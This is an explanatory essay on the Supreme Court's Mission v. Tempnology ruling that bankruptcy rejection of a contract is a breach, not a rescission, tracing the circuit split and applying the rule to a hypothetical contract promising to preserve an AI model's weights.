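# Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology: What Survives When a Bankrupt Company Rejects a Contract, and What That Means for Promises Made to AI Systems

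## How bankruptcy lets a company stop performing its contracts

American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company "reject" many of its contracts, which means that it stops performing them with a court's approval. In *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that rejection breaches a contract but does not undo it, so the other side keeps the rights the contract had already given it. The case concerned a sportswear maker's trademarks, but the rule applies to nearly any contract that a company is still performing when it files for bankruptcy. That would include a contract in which an AI developer promised benefits to one of its own AI systems, as some researchers have proposed. No court appears to have decided such a case, so any prediction about how that promise would be treated has to be based on commercial cases.

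Suppose an AI developer signs a contract with a trustee who acts for the benefit of one of the developer's models. At signing, the developer gives the trustee a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and a license to run the model. The developer also promises to preserve the model on its own servers for twenty years and to pay $900,000 into a trust for the model in five years. In return, the trustee agrees to interview the model every year and send the developer a report. A year later, before paying any of the money, the developer files for bankruptcy.

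An AI system is not a legal person today, so a human, an organization or a trustee (the rights-holder) must hold the rights on its behalf. We assume from here on that this arrangement is an executory contract, meaning that both sides still have obligations to perform.

The bankruptcy is the most realistic part of the example. Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, filed in Delaware on October 12, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and possible litigation liabilities, and it listed more than 200 creditors. Ruwitch (2026), in *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy*, also mentions the loss of top talent. A company in that position has many contracts to sort through. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's alert *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, most of a typical AI company's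 arrangements are executory, including its data licenses and its agreements for computing power.

### The estate, and the choice to assume or reject

The filing creates a bankruptcy estate, the pool of property from which creditors are paid. The U.S. Code's section on *Property of the estate* (2011) defines it broadly, as all the legal or equitable interests in property that the debtor (the company that has filed) had when the case began. The estate therefore includes the developer's servers, its cash, its own copy of the model and its right to the yearly reports. The filing usually also triggers an automatic stay, an injunction that stops "most collection activities" against the debtor, including lawsuits, according to the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*. While the stay is in effect, the rights-holder cannot simply sue to make the developer keep its promises.

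Who runs the estate depends on the kind of case. In Chapter 7, a bankruptcy trustee sells the debtor's property and divides the proceeds. In Chapter 11, the debtor tries to reorganize and usually goes on running its own business, with most of a bankruptcy trustee's powers. (A bankruptcy trustee works for the creditors and has nothing to do with the trustee who holds rights for the model.)

An executory contract is both an asset and a liability for the estate. The developer is due to receive reports, but it also has to host a model and pay $900,000. Under 11 U.S.C. § 365(a), the debtor may therefore assume or reject the contract, subject to the court's approval. Assuming the contract means taking on its burdens along with its benefits. A debtor that has defaulted must cure the default or show that it promptly will, compensate the counterparty (the non-bankrupt side) for its losses, and give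 adequate assurance of future performance. After assuming a contract, the debtor can often assign it to someone else, such as a buyer of the business. Rejecting the contract means refusing to perform it any further. The debtor must assume or reject the whole contract, so the developer could not keep its right to the reports and drop the payment.

Courts often disagree about which contracts are executory because the Bankruptcy Code doesn't define the term. The Senate report on section 365 described them as contracts on which some performance remains due on both sides, and added that a promissory note with only repayment left does not usually qualify. Many courts use a stricter test devised by the legal scholar Vern Countryman: each side must have so much left to do that stopping would be a material, or serious, breach. *A New Approach to Executory Contracts*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*,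 describes skeptical judges who often find a contract non-executory to deny relief that strikes them as unseemly. A debtor can neither assume nor reject a non-executory contract, as the Fourth Circuit explained in a 1995 case quoted in the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 59 Executory Contracts Bankruptcy*. In the example, without the yearly interviews, only the developer would have anything left to do, and its $900,000 promise would look like an ordinary unpaid debt.

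Bankruptcy Judge Whitman Holt (2020), writing a year after *Mission*, counted the right to pick and choose among contracts as one of the Bankruptcy Code's extraordinary powers. It is justified as a way to rescue businesses that might otherwise close. In *NLRB v. Bildisco & Bildisco* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court called the power vital to Chapter 11 because it can free the estate from obligations that hinder a reorganization.

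Bildisco was a New Jersey distributor of building supplies, and its contract with a union stated that it would bind the parties even in bankruptcy. That clause did not put the contract beyond rejection. At the hearing the only witness was one of Bildisco's partners, who testified that rejection would save about $100,000 in 1981, and the bankruptcy court gave its permission. The Supreme Court wanted more than that for a union contract: proof that the contract burdened the estate, and a careful look at whether the equities favored rejection. (Congress wrote separate rules for union contracts later the same year.)

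For ordinary contracts, courts apply an easier test, the "business judgment" rule, and defer to the debtor's view of what is good for the estate. The Justice Department cites an Alabama bankruptcy decision under which courts should approve the debtor's choice unless they find bad faith or a gross abuse of discretion. Section 365 has no stricter test for promises made for an AI system's sake, so the developer would probably need to show little more than that the hosting and the payment cost more than the reports are worth.

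A bankrupt company can take time to decide whether to keep or reject a contract. In Chapter 7, a contract of this kind counts as rejected if the bankruptcy trustee does nothing for 60 days, unless the court allows longer. In Chapter 11, the debtor can wait until the court confirms a reorganization plan, though the counterparty may ask the judge to set an earlier date. The wait is uncomfortable for the counterparty. The Court in *Bildisco* held, by five votes to four, that the union's contract was not enforceable against the company between the filing and any assumption. A debtor that keeps taking benefits from the other side in the meantime owes only their reasonable value. The rights-holder also could not escape through a clause ending the contract if the developer became insolvent or filed for bankruptcy, because section 365(e) overrides most such clauses.

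### Why the date of the breach matters

Under section 365(g), rejection "constitutes a breach" of the contract, and if the debtor never assumed the contract, the breach is treated as having happened immediately before the filing. Suppose the developer filed on March 1 and rejected the contract on September 1. The breach would legally date from just before the March 1 filing, even though the developer was still hosting the model that day and had missed no payment. A New York bankruptcy court called this a "legal fiction" in a passage that another New York court quoted in *In re OPM Leasing Services, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 1987).

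According to the Senate report, the purpose of the fiction is to make the counterparty's loss a prepetition claim, a demand for money that the law treats as arising before the bankruptcy. Section 502(g) of the Bankruptcy Code directs the court to determine the claim on that basis. Unless collateral secures it, the claim ranks with the debtor's other unsecured debts.

Numbers make the effect plain. Put the rights-holder's loss at $1 million. Of this, $900,000 is the payment, and $100,000 is the court's estimate of what it would cost to host the model elsewhere for the remaining nineteen years. (Bankruptcy courts do put figures on promises that are not about money. The Court in *Bildisco* expected them to estimate the value of lost seniority rights.) Lenders with collateral and the expenses of the bankruptcy case come first. Suppose that $10 million is then left for unsecured creditors, whose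 claims add up to $200 million:

- $10 million ÷ $200 million = 5 cents on the dollar
- $1,000,000 × 0.05 = $50,000 for the rights-holder

That amount is half of what the hosting alone would cost, and the rights-holder will generally have to file a proof of claim to receive it.

Suppose instead that the developer had assumed the contract in Chapter 11 and rejected it some months later. The breach would then date from the rejection, and the loss would generally rank as an expense of running the estate, ahead of the old debts. If the estate could cover its expenses, the rights-holder would collect the full $1 million. The promises and the loss are the same in both versions, so the $950,000 difference comes from the legal date of the breach.

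### Breach, termination, rescission and avoidance

Both companies in *Mission* accepted that the debtor could stop performing and that the counterparty had a prepetition claim for damages. They disagreed about rights that the counterparty already held and could use without further help from the debtor. In the example, these granted rights are the copy of the weights and the license to run it. What happens to them depends on which of four legal events has occurred.

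| Event | Who brings it about | The copy and the license | The hosting and the $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | The developer, by failing to perform | The rights-holder keeps them if it continues the contract | The rights-holder can claim damages |
| Termination by the injured side | The rights-holder, in answer to a serious breach | The license ends and the copy goes back | Both sides stop performing, and the rights-holder can claim damages |
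| Rescission | A party with legal grounds for undoing the contract | They return to the developer | The promises fall away, and each side gives back what it received |
| Avoidance | The debtor or a bankruptcy trustee, by proving the conditions that the Bankruptcy Code sets | They return to the estate | The debtor's choice to assume or reject usually settles these |

A breach is a failure to perform. It entitles the injured side to damages and, if the failure is serious, to choose whether to continue the contract or end it. Only the injured side gets that choice. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Court's opinion in *Mission*, gave the example of a law firm that may keep a leased photocopier after the dealer stops servicing it. The developer likewise cannot stop the hosting and then use its own failure as a reason to take the copy back. Ending the contract would spare the rights-holder the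 yearly interviews, but it would also end the license, so a rights-holder whose purpose is to preserve the model would be unlikely to choose it.

Rescission returns both sides to where they stood before they signed the contract, and any rights the contract granted go back to whoever granted them. Termination only stops the contract from that point on. Outside bankruptcy, a party needs a reason to rescind, such as fraud by the other side or a mistake that both sides shared, and its own unwillingness to perform is not enough.

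Avoidance also reverses something already done, but it comes from bankruptcy law and applies to particular transfers rather than the whole contract. The best-known target is the fraudulent transfer. Despite the name, this doesn't require intent to cheat, and the U.S. Courts' definition includes transfers for which the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value. If the developer was already insolvent when it signed, and gave away a valuable copy of its model for a few interviews and reports, the estate might have a case for getting the copy back. The estate would have to prove that case, whereas rejection needs only a plausible economic reason, as the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Mission*.

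The wording of section 365(g) suggests that rejection resembles breach, but the belief that rejection ends a contract was common enough to appear in an official definition. Public.Law's *executory contracts* reproduces an entry, which it credits to the federal courts' glossary, that explains "reject it" as "terminate the contract". The current glossary on the courts' website doesn't contain those words. Tempnology, the debtor in *Mission*, wanted something closer to rescission. In their main Supreme Court brief, its lawyers, Sklar, Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues (2019), started from the statement in *Bildisco* that a contract the debtor has not assumed is not enforceable. Tempnology argued that rejection ended the counterparty's rights along with the debtor's duties, except in certain leases, sales and licenses for which Congress had written special rules.

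If that were the general rule, the rights-holder in the example could lose both the copy and the license and receive only $50,000. If rejection is only a breach, the rights-holder gets the same $50,000 and keeps the model. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about which rule applied.

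## The Coolcore license and the disagreement among the courts

Tempnology, of Portsmouth, New Hampshire, made towels, socks, headbands and other accessories that stay cool during exercise, and sold them under the brands Coolcore and Dr. Cool. On November 21, 2012, it signed a marketing and distribution agreement with Mission Product Holdings, which markets sports technology. Their dispute over the agreement reached the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, where Judge Kayatta (2018), in *In re Tempnology, LLC*, sorted the rights Mission had received into three groups.

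The distribution rights covered thirteen types of product in the United States. Tempnology promised not to license or sell six of them, including towels, hoodies and bandanas, to anyone but Mission. A promise not to do something is called a negative covenant. For the other seven, such as socks and yoga mats, Tempnology kept the right to sell to vertically integrated companies and to customers outside the sporting-goods trade. The exclusivity also depended on Mission meeting certain purchasing forecasts.

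The agreement also gave Mission a license to Tempnology's products and to the patents, designs and other intellectual property behind them. The license was nonexclusive, so Tempnology could keep using the technology and licensing it to others. But it was also perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, transferable and royalty-free, and Mission could copy and modify the products and let other companies do the same. Bankruptcy Judge Michael Deasy, who heard the case first, thought the license was partly there to protect Mission if Tempnology ended the deal after Mission had built a market.

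That license excluded trademarks. The agreement gave Mission a separate, much narrower license to use the Coolcore name and logo. Mission could not transfer this license, which lasted only through the contract and its wind-down period. Mission had to follow any written guidelines and could not use the marks in a disparaging or inaccurate way. Tempnology could review and approve every use except those it had approved in advance.

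### From termination to bankruptcy

Either company could end the agreement without giving a reason, but Mission would then keep its distribution and trademark rights during a wind-down of about two years. Mission gave notice on June 30, 2014. Three weeks later, Tempnology tried to end the agreement immediately, claiming Mission had broken it by hiring Tempnology's former president. An arbitrator decided in June 2015 that the agreement was still in force. Mission could therefore expect to keep the distribution rights and the trademark license until July 1, 2016, and the license to the other intellectual property forever.

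Tempnology made a profit in 2012 but lost millions of dollars in 2013 and 2014. It filed for Chapter 11 on September 1, 2015, ten months before the end of the wind-down. The next day it asked the bankruptcy court for permission to reject seventeen contracts, including Mission's. It also asked to sell nearly all its assets in a free-and-clear sale, in which the buyer takes property free of other parties' interests. In its court papers, Tempnology blamed Mission for the bankruptcy, arguing that Mission had failed to do its part and that the exclusive distribution rights had then "suffocated" Tempnology's ability to market its own products.

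Mission objected that the contract was not executory, but Deasy approved the rejection on October 2, subject to whatever rights Mission could keep under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. Congress added that section in 1988 in response to a Fourth Circuit decision discussed below. It lets a licensee of "intellectual property" keep its rights after the licensor rejects the license. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes patents, copyrights and trade secrets but does not mention trademarks.

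### What each court decided

Three courts then ruled on which rights Mission still had. Mission appealed Deasy's decision to the Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, three bankruptcy judges who review their colleagues' rulings, and then to the First Circuit.

| Mission's rights | Bankruptcy court (November 2015) | Bankruptcy Appellate Panel (November 2016) | First Circuit (January 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
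| Exclusive distribution | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Perpetual license to patents and other non-trademark property | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Trademark license | Lost | Kept, as far as the contract and nonbankruptcy law allow | Lost |

The perpetual license was not in dispute, because Tempnology conceded that section 365(n) protected it. Mission argued that the same section also protected its exclusive distribution rights. The section lets a licensee enforce "any exclusivity provision of such contract", and Mission's contract plainly had one. All three courts read those words to cover only exclusive rights to the intellectual property itself, such as an exclusive license to use a patent. Mission had only an exclusive right to sell certain goods, and Tempnology could use the same patents to make other products. The Bankruptcy Appellate Panel added that, on Mission's reading, companies could make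 any contract "rejection proof" by inserting an intellectual-property license, however remote from the rest of the deal.

Mission also argued that the towels and wraps were an "embodiment" of the intellectual property, which section 365(n) also protects. The First Circuit looked to the Senate report on the section, which lists as examples a prototype, a computer program's source code and the genetic material needed to make a biotechnology product. The licensee must have a right to the item under the contract, and the item must already exist on the day of the bankruptcy filing. Kayatta inferred that the provision is meant to let a licensee use its license, and an exclusive right to sell towels had nothing to do with that purpose.

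The argument that rejection by itself does not extinguish a negative covenant might also have helped Mission, but the First Circuit refused to consider it because Mission had not raised it in the bankruptcy court. The court therefore ruled on the exclusive rights under section 365(n) and did not decide whether those rights could survive simply because rejection is a breach.

The courts disagreed about the trademark license. Deasy reasoned that Congress had listed six kinds of protected property and knowingly left out trademarks, so Mission's right to use them ended with the rejection. The Bankruptcy Appellate Panel agreed that section 365(n) did not protect Mission's trademark rights, but it noted that section 365(g) classifies rejection as a breach, and outside bankruptcy a licensor's breach does not necessarily end the license. The Panel therefore held that the terms of the agreement and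 nonbankruptcy law determined Mission's trademark rights. The First Circuit restored Deasy's ruling by two votes to one.

The Panel issued its decision more than four months after the trademark license would have expired, so by then the dispute was about money. Kayatta explained that the practical issue was whether Mission's losses during the wind-down counted as a prepetition claim or a liability that arose after the filing.

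### The argument that rejection ends a license

The leading authority for ending the license was the Fourth Circuit's *Lubrizol Enterprises, Inc. v. Richmond Metal Finishers, Inc.* (1985). Richmond owned a process for coating metal. In July 1982 it gave Lubrizol a nonexclusive license to use the process and agreed to defend infringement suits, tell Lubrizol about other licenses, and lower Lubrizol's royalties if another licensee got a better rate. Lubrizol agreed not to use the process until May 1983, and it still had not used it when Richmond filed for Chapter 11 in August 1983.

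The coating process was Richmond's main asset. Its president testified that the company could sell or license the process more easily if Lubrizol had no rights in it, and Lubrizol did not contest this. A district court still refused to allow the rejection, partly because it thought Lubrizol would keep some rights to the technology whatever Richmond did. The Fourth Circuit reversed. It accepted that section 365(g) treats rejection as a breach, but concluded from the legislative history that Congress meant the injured side to have only damages. Lubrizol could not keep its rights through specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract, even if it could have obtained one outside bankruptcy. It also could not rely on terms in its contract that allowed continued use after a breach by Richmond.

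The rest of section 365 gave this reading some support. Congress had written a special rule for tenants whose landlord goes bankrupt, but no comparable one for technology licensees. If every counterparty kept its rights anyway, it is hard to see why tenants needed their own rule. The judges admitted that their decision could discourage companies from dealing with a business in financial trouble, but they thought Congress had accepted that consequence.

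This reasoning has a gap, though, because a rule against forcing the debtor to perform does not show that the licensee must stop using what it licensed. Specific performance makes the other side do something. Lubrizol wanted Richmond's help with lawsuits and notice of other licenses, but to coat metal it only needed Richmond to leave it alone.

The First Circuit had a better argument for trademarks, because it identified work that the debtor would still have to do. If Mission put the Coolcore logo on towels that did not stay cool, customers would blame Coolcore. The public relies on trademarks to know where goods come from and how good they are, so the law requires an owner who licenses a mark to monitor the quality of what the licensee sells. An owner who fails to do this has granted a "naked license" and may lose the mark. Kayatta could cite a 2011 decision for that rule from the Seventh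 Circuit, the court on the other side of the split.

If Mission's license survived, Tempnology would have to keep checking Mission's goods, which takes time and money, or risk losing its brand. Anyone who bought the brand would face the same choice, and would presumably pay less for it. Rejection is supposed to free the estate from burdens like this. Patent owners have no duty to police their licensees, which might explain why Congress protected patent licenses but not trademark licenses.

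Kayatta also thought that losing a trademark license usually hurts less than losing a patent license. Mission could keep making cooling towels, as long as it sold them under another name. And once the two companies had parted, the Coolcore logo on Mission's goods might mislead customers. He accepted that some of a counterparty's rights can survive rejection, as when the First Circuit had earlier allowed a counterparty to recover its own property from a debtor that had rejected their contract. But Mission wanted to keep using the debtor's property, and Kayatta warned that if the court allowed that, exclusive distribution rights might survive next.

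Judge Juan Torruella, who dissented on the trademark license, pointed out that the agreement already required Mission to follow Tempnology's guidelines and use the marks accurately. Tempnology could go to court if Mission did not. That only partly answers the concern about the burden of policing quality, since someone still has to notice poor-quality towels and pay the lawyers. The Supreme Court later gave a different answer, which did not depend on the burden being small.

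### The argument that the license survives

In *Sunbeam Products, Incorporated v. Chicago American Manufacturing*, a case about box fans, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2012) had already rejected the Fourth Circuit's view. Lakewood Engineering & Manufacturing was losing money on every fan it made, so in 2008 it hired Chicago American Manufacturing to make them. Chicago American could use Lakewood's patents and put Lakewood's trademarks on the fans, which it would ship to stores such as Sears and Walmart on Lakewood's instructions.

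Lakewood estimated that it would need about 1.2 million fans for the 2009 season. The company was in obvious financial trouble, so Chicago American did not want to spend money preparing for production without some assurance of payment. Lakewood therefore agreed that Chicago American could sell the 2009 Lakewood-branded fans for its own account if Lakewood did not buy them.

Three months into the contract, several creditors forced Lakewood into bankruptcy. The bankruptcy trustee sold the business, including its patents and trademarks, to Sunbeam Products, which traded as Jarden. Jarden did not want the fans in Chicago American's inventory or want them competing with its own products. The trustee rejected the contract. When Chicago American kept making and selling the fans, Jarden sued. Lakewood's creditors were to receive 25 percent of anything Jarden recovered.

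Easterbrook began with the words of section 365(g), that rejection "constitutes a breach", and asked what would have happened if Lakewood had broken the contract before the bankruptcy. Lakewood's duties included supplying motors for the fans. If it had failed to supply them, Chicago American could have treated its own obligations as over, or it could have bought motors elsewhere, charged Lakewood for the extra cost, and carried on with the contract. Lakewood could not have ended Chicago American's right to sell the fans by failing to do its own part. Since rejection is a breach, the same must be true in bankruptcy. Chicago American can claim damages for the promises Lakewood did not perform, and it keeps its rights under the contract.

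Leases work the same way. A bankrupt landlord can reject a lease and owe damages instead of making repairs, but it cannot use the rejection to evict the tenant and rent the premises to somebody else for more. Lakewood's trustee had not tried to use the avoidance powers. Easterbrook cited several scholars who thought the Fourth Circuit had confused rejection with avoidance. He also observed that the court wrote mostly about whether the license was executory and very little about what rejection does.

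He drew no conclusion from the absence of the word "trademark" from the Code's definition of intellectual property. He wrote that "an omission is just an omission" and that section 365(n) does not affect trademarks one way or the other, so the answer has to come from section 365(g).

This seems the more natural reading of the statute, and it fits the bargain the two companies had made. But the opinion does not discuss quality control. The First Circuit criticized this omission, complaining that Easterbrook had simply assumed a debtor could be free of all its duties while the trademark license continued. The omission perhaps mattered less in a dispute over a single season's fans than it would for a license of many years.

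### Positions between the two rules

Some judges wanted to protect trademark licensees without adopting a rule for every case. They relied mainly on *In re Exide Technologies*, a Third Circuit case in which Judge Roth (2010) wrote the court's opinion. In 1991 Exide had sold its industrial battery business to the company now called EnerSys for about $135 million. The deal included a perpetual, exclusive and royalty-free license to use the Exide name on industrial batteries. In 2000 Exide decided to return to that market. It bought another battery maker, but it could not use its own name there and had to compete against EnerSys's "Exide" batteries. It asked for the name back, and EnerSys refused. After filing for bankruptcy in 2002, Exide tried to recover the name by rejecting the agreement, and both the bankruptcy court and the district court allowed it.

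The Third Circuit ruled the other way without deciding what rejection does to a license. EnerSys had paid the full price and had operated under the agreement for more than ten years, and Roth concluded that it had no material obligation left. The contract was therefore not executory, and Exide could not reject it. EnerSys had a duty to meet Exide's quality standards, but Exide had never given it any. Exide thus seems not to have found policing its licensee much of a burden, which bears on the First Circuit's later argument about that burden, although such neglect also puts a mark at risk.

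Judge Thomas Ambro joined the opinion but wrote separately that EnerSys should have kept the name even if the contract had been executory. Because the definition of intellectual property omits trademarks, many bankruptcy courts had inferred that Congress wanted the Fourth Circuit's rule to continue for them. Ambro thought this was a mistake, because the Senate committee had explained the omission in its report. The committee wrote that trademark licenses depend heavily on quality control, that the subject needed more study, and that Congress would meanwhile leave bankruptcy courts to develop an "equitable treatment" of the problem. Ambro also wrote that letting a licensor take back rights it had bargained away makes bankruptcy "more a sword than a shield".

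Ambro's opinion combined two ideas that later judges separated. The first was that rejection is not rescission, which would protect a licensee in all circumstances. The second was that the lower courts should have used their equitable powers, meaning their discretion to reach a fair result, to give Exide a fresh start without taking the name from EnerSys. A New Jersey bankruptcy court developed the second idea in *In re Crumbs Bake Shop* (2014), holding that judges should decide case by case whether a trademark licensee keeps its rights. It found that taking those rights from the Crumbs licensees would be unfair. The bankruptcy judge in the fan case had likewise ruled for Chicago American "on equitable grounds", because the company had invested so much in making the fans.

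Easterbrook upheld that judge's result but rejected her reasoning. He noted that hundreds of bankruptcy judges have many different ideas of what is fair. Some will sympathize with a licensee that relied on its contract, and others with the creditors, who may recover more if the debtor can cancel the license. He thought parties' rights should depend on the Code instead. The First Circuit disagreed with him about trademarks but also rejected the case-by-case approach.

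Torruella tried to keep both of Ambro's ideas. He agreed with the majority that section 365(n) protected neither the exclusive distribution rights nor the trademark license. But because rejection is a breach, he would have looked to the agreement and to nonbankruptcy law to decide what Mission kept, as the Bankruptcy Appellate Panel had done. He also relied on the Senate report and said the court should find an "equitable remedy". Congress had passed section 365(n) to correct the Fourth Circuit's decision, and he could not see why it would have wanted courts to keep applying that decision to trademarks.

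The majority replied that Torruella claimed to follow the Seventh Circuit while bringing back the equitable approach that court had rejected. It also objected that he treated one line of a committee report as part of the statute. When Congress wants judges to weigh the equities, it writes that into the Code, as it did in the rules for rejecting union contracts. On a practical level, the majority worried that a judge weighing the burden of quality control would have to guess how the licensee would behave, and that companies already fighting each other, like Mission and Tempnology, would probably need more supervision than most.

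These are good objections to a case-by-case test, but they barely weaken Torruella's conclusion. The Bankruptcy Appellate Panel had refused to rely on the Senate report, for the same reasons as the majority, and still found from section 365(g) alone that Mission's trademark rights survived.

### The Supreme Court takes the case

When the Seventh Circuit decided the fan case, it acknowledged that its ruling conflicted with the Fourth Circuit's. Easterbrook circulated the opinion to all the court's active judges, and none wanted to rehear the case. The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) denied Sunbeam's petition for review on December 10 of that year.

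The conflict was a little indirect at that stage. The Fourth Circuit's case concerned a metal-coating process, and section 365(n) had protected licensees of that sort of technology since 1988. The Fourth Circuit's decision still mattered because many bankruptcy courts applied its reasoning to trademarks. Kayatta wrote in 2018 that the Seventh Circuit was the only federal appeals court to have squarely addressed trademark licenses. His own decision made the conflict direct, because a trademark licensee in the First Circuit now lost its rights when the licensor rejected the contract, while one in the Seventh kept whatever rights it would have had after an ordinary breach. The Third Circuit had taken neither side, since Ambro wrote only for himself.

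The Supreme Court agreed to hear Mission's case on October 26, 2018. Its order in *Mission Prod. Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2018) limited review to the first question in Mission's petition. The question was whether a licensor's rejection of a license agreement ends rights that "would survive the licensor's breach under applicable nonbankruptcy law". It did not mention trademarks, and a yes would have supported the Fourth Circuit's old rule as well as the First Circuit's new one. The Court answered no in May 2019. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Supreme Court Reiterates That Rejection of Executory Contract Constitutes Breach*, the justices resolved the split by reversing the First Circuit and siding with the Seventh.

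## Why the Supreme Court held that rejection is a breach

The U.S. Supreme Court started with the text of the Bankruptcy Code to choose between the First and Seventh Circuits' readings of rejection. Justice Kagan thought the wording of section 365(g) resolved much of the question. It says that rejection "constitutes a breach", and the Code neither defines "breach" nor uses it in a technical sense. When Congress uses a familiar legal term in the Code without defining it, courts generally assume that the term keeps its established meaning. The effect of rejection therefore depends on what a breach does in ordinary contract law.

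### The photocopier lease

Kagan illustrated this with a photocopier lease. A dealer leases the machine to a law firm and agrees to service it every month, and the firm pays a monthly fee. Partway through the lease, the dealer stops servicing the machine, which is a material breach. The firm can keep the copier, continue paying the fee and sue for the loss of the service. Or it can end the lease, return the copier, stop paying and sue for its losses. The dealer does not have that choice, so it cannot get the copier back by refusing to service it.

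Now suppose the dealer files for Chapter 11 and rejects the lease. It may stop servicing the copier, but the firm can still choose between ending the lease and continuing to use and pay for the machine. The only difference from a breach outside bankruptcy is that the law treats the breach as occurring just before the filing, which makes the firm's damages a prepetition claim. Say the lease has two years left and another company would service the copier for $50 a month. The firm's loss is $1,200, which it could recover in full from a solvent dealer. If prepetition claims are paid at 5 cents on the dollar, it gets $60.

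The contract Kagan called "made-up" comes from the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (2018), as the law professor Ronald Mann pointed out the day after the decision in *Justices narrow bankrupts' power to rescind contracts in bankruptcy*. The government also described a car dealer who stops changing the oil and a landlord who refuses to pay a family's cable bill. Mission Product Holdings' *Reply Brief for Petitioner* uses an example from the bankruptcy scholar Douglas Baird, in which a shop sells someone a toaster and promises a loaf of bread every week for two years. If the bread stops after a year, the shop owes damages, but it can't take the toaster back.

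The toaster is an easier case than the photocopier because the buyer owns the toaster outright. The dealer still owns the copier, just as Tempnology still owned the Coolcore name, and the law firm has only a temporary right to use it, which it must keep paying for. The photocopier example therefore addresses the First Circuit's worry about letting a counterparty keep using the debtor's property.

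Tempnology's *Brief for Respondent* (2019) tried to distinguish such cases because they involve physical objects in someone else's possession. But the dealer has to leave the copier where it is because of the lease, regardless of who has the machine. Danielle Spinelli, arguing for Mission, also told the justices that Tempnology had conceded the most important point, which was that outside bankruptcy, its own breach would not have ended Mission's license.

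### Why the Code calls rejection a breach

Tempnology's best textual argument was that Congress chose the word "reject", which has no exact counterpart outside bankruptcy. If Congress had wanted to give debtors only the ordinary ability to break a contract, it could have said so. In 1997 a commission Congress had set up proposed replacing "rejection" with "election to breach", but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

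*Executory Contracts in Bankruptcy: Understanding 'Rejection'*, Michael Andrew's 1988 article in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, explains why bankruptcy law needs the separate term "rejection". Mission Product Holdings' *Brief for Petitioner* relies heavily on Andrew's theory. Under that theory, the bankruptcy estate is legally separate from the debtor, so it never signed the contract. The estate takes responsibility for the contract by assuming it and declines that responsibility by rejecting it. After rejection, the contract still binds the debtor, which will not perform it.

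If the estate was never a party to the contract, its refusal to perform might not count as a breach, and the counterparty might have no claim to file. On Andrew's account, section 365(g) resolves that doubt in the counterparty's favor. The Department of Justice quoted his view that the breach rule was designed to "buttress" the counterparty's rights against the estate, not to diminish them.

Mission's brief illustrates the estate's choice with a merchant who agrees, before filing for bankruptcy, to ship a customer 1,000 widgets a month for ten months at $1 each. If the market price then falls to 50 cents, the estate can buy the widgets for $5,000 and collect $10,000, so it should assume the contract. If the price rises to $2, the estate would have to spend $20,000 to collect the same $10,000, so it should reject the contract and leave the customer with a damages claim. This calculation covers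 only widgets not yet shipped, so if the merchant had delivered 3,000 before filing, rejection would give the estate no reason to take them back.

The theory also fits the older cases. Long before section 365 existed, bankruptcy trustees could decline to take on a bankrupt's unprofitable contracts. In *Vass v. Conron Brothers Co.* (1932), a bankrupt landlord had promised to refrigerate the space it rented out. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, held that the trustee could refuse to do so but could not eject the tenants. Congress wrote the power to "assume or reject" into the statute in 1938, along with the rule that rejection is a breach. But the older cases were not unanimous. In 1912 an Oregon court let a receiver end a tenant's occupancy even though the tenant had a right to renew.

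Tempnology pointed out that Andrew himself called rejection "a radical departure from normal contract law". An entity that can review someone else's contracts and decline the bad ones is unusual, but it doesn't follow that declining a contract also cancels what the other side has already received.

Tempnology cited a line from *Bildisco* that an unassumed contract "is not an enforceable contract". Mission Product Holdings replied that Tempnology had taken the line out of context. The Court in *Bildisco* had written that a union agreement awaiting the debtor's decision was unenforceable "within the meaning of" the National Labor Relations Act. If the agreement had been unenforceable for every purpose, it could not have been breached, and the union would have had no claim. Kagan cited *Bildisco* for several other points but did not discuss this line. That is a gap in the opinion, since Tempnology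 relied on the line so heavily, but Mission's answer seems good enough to fill it.

Tempnology's last textual argument relied on the Code's very broad definition of "claim". Before 1934, a landlord could keep suing a company for rent that came due after its bankruptcy, which made a fresh start difficult. Congress responded by bringing future obligations into the bankruptcy case. Tempnology inferred that rejection turns every right under the contract into a claim for money. But the definition only determines how the law treats a counterparty's losses from a breach, and the question before the Court was which rights the counterparty loses.

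By 2019 most of the leading bankruptcy treatises agreed with Andrew. But Tempnology disputed that there was an academic consensus about trademarks. Of the 25 articles that a group of law professors had cited in support of Mission, it counted twelve that did not discuss trademark licenses and six that either agreed with Tempnology or called for legislation. So scholars probably agreed more about what rejection is than about how to treat trademarks.

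### The estate gets only what the debtor had

Kagan next compared her reading with a general rule of bankruptcy law, that the estate cannot own more than the debtor did. She took the rule from *Board of Trade of Chicago v. Johnson* (1924). In that case, a member of the Chicago Board of Trade had gone bankrupt. The exchange's rules barred a member from transferring his seat until he had paid his debts to other members, but the trustee wanted to sell the seat for the benefit of all the creditors. The Court held that the seat belonged to the estate but was still subject to the restriction, so the other members had to be paid first.

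The same reasoning applies to the Coolcore name. The day before the filing, Tempnology owned trademarks that Mission had a right to use, and it could not have sold them free of that right. If rejection ended the license, the estate would own trademarks that Mission had no right to use, which is more than Tempnology had.

Tempnology answered that the 1924 case was not about rejection and that the exchange had created the seat with the restriction built in. It also argued that Mission never had a property interest in the trademarks. The license was nonexclusive, so Mission could not stop others from using the name, and under the agreement, using the marks created no interest in them beyond the limited license. Kagan avoided this dispute. She wrote of a debtor that is "subject to a counterparty's contractual right", such as a right to keep a copier or use a trademark, and did not require the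 right to be property in any stricter sense.

Mann expected licensing lawyers to object here. Kagan treated a license as something the licensor has already handed over, but many of these lawyers think of it as "a bare commitment not to sue for infringement", which the licensor has to keep honoring. On their view, a license looks rather like the future performance that rejection lets a debtor stop.

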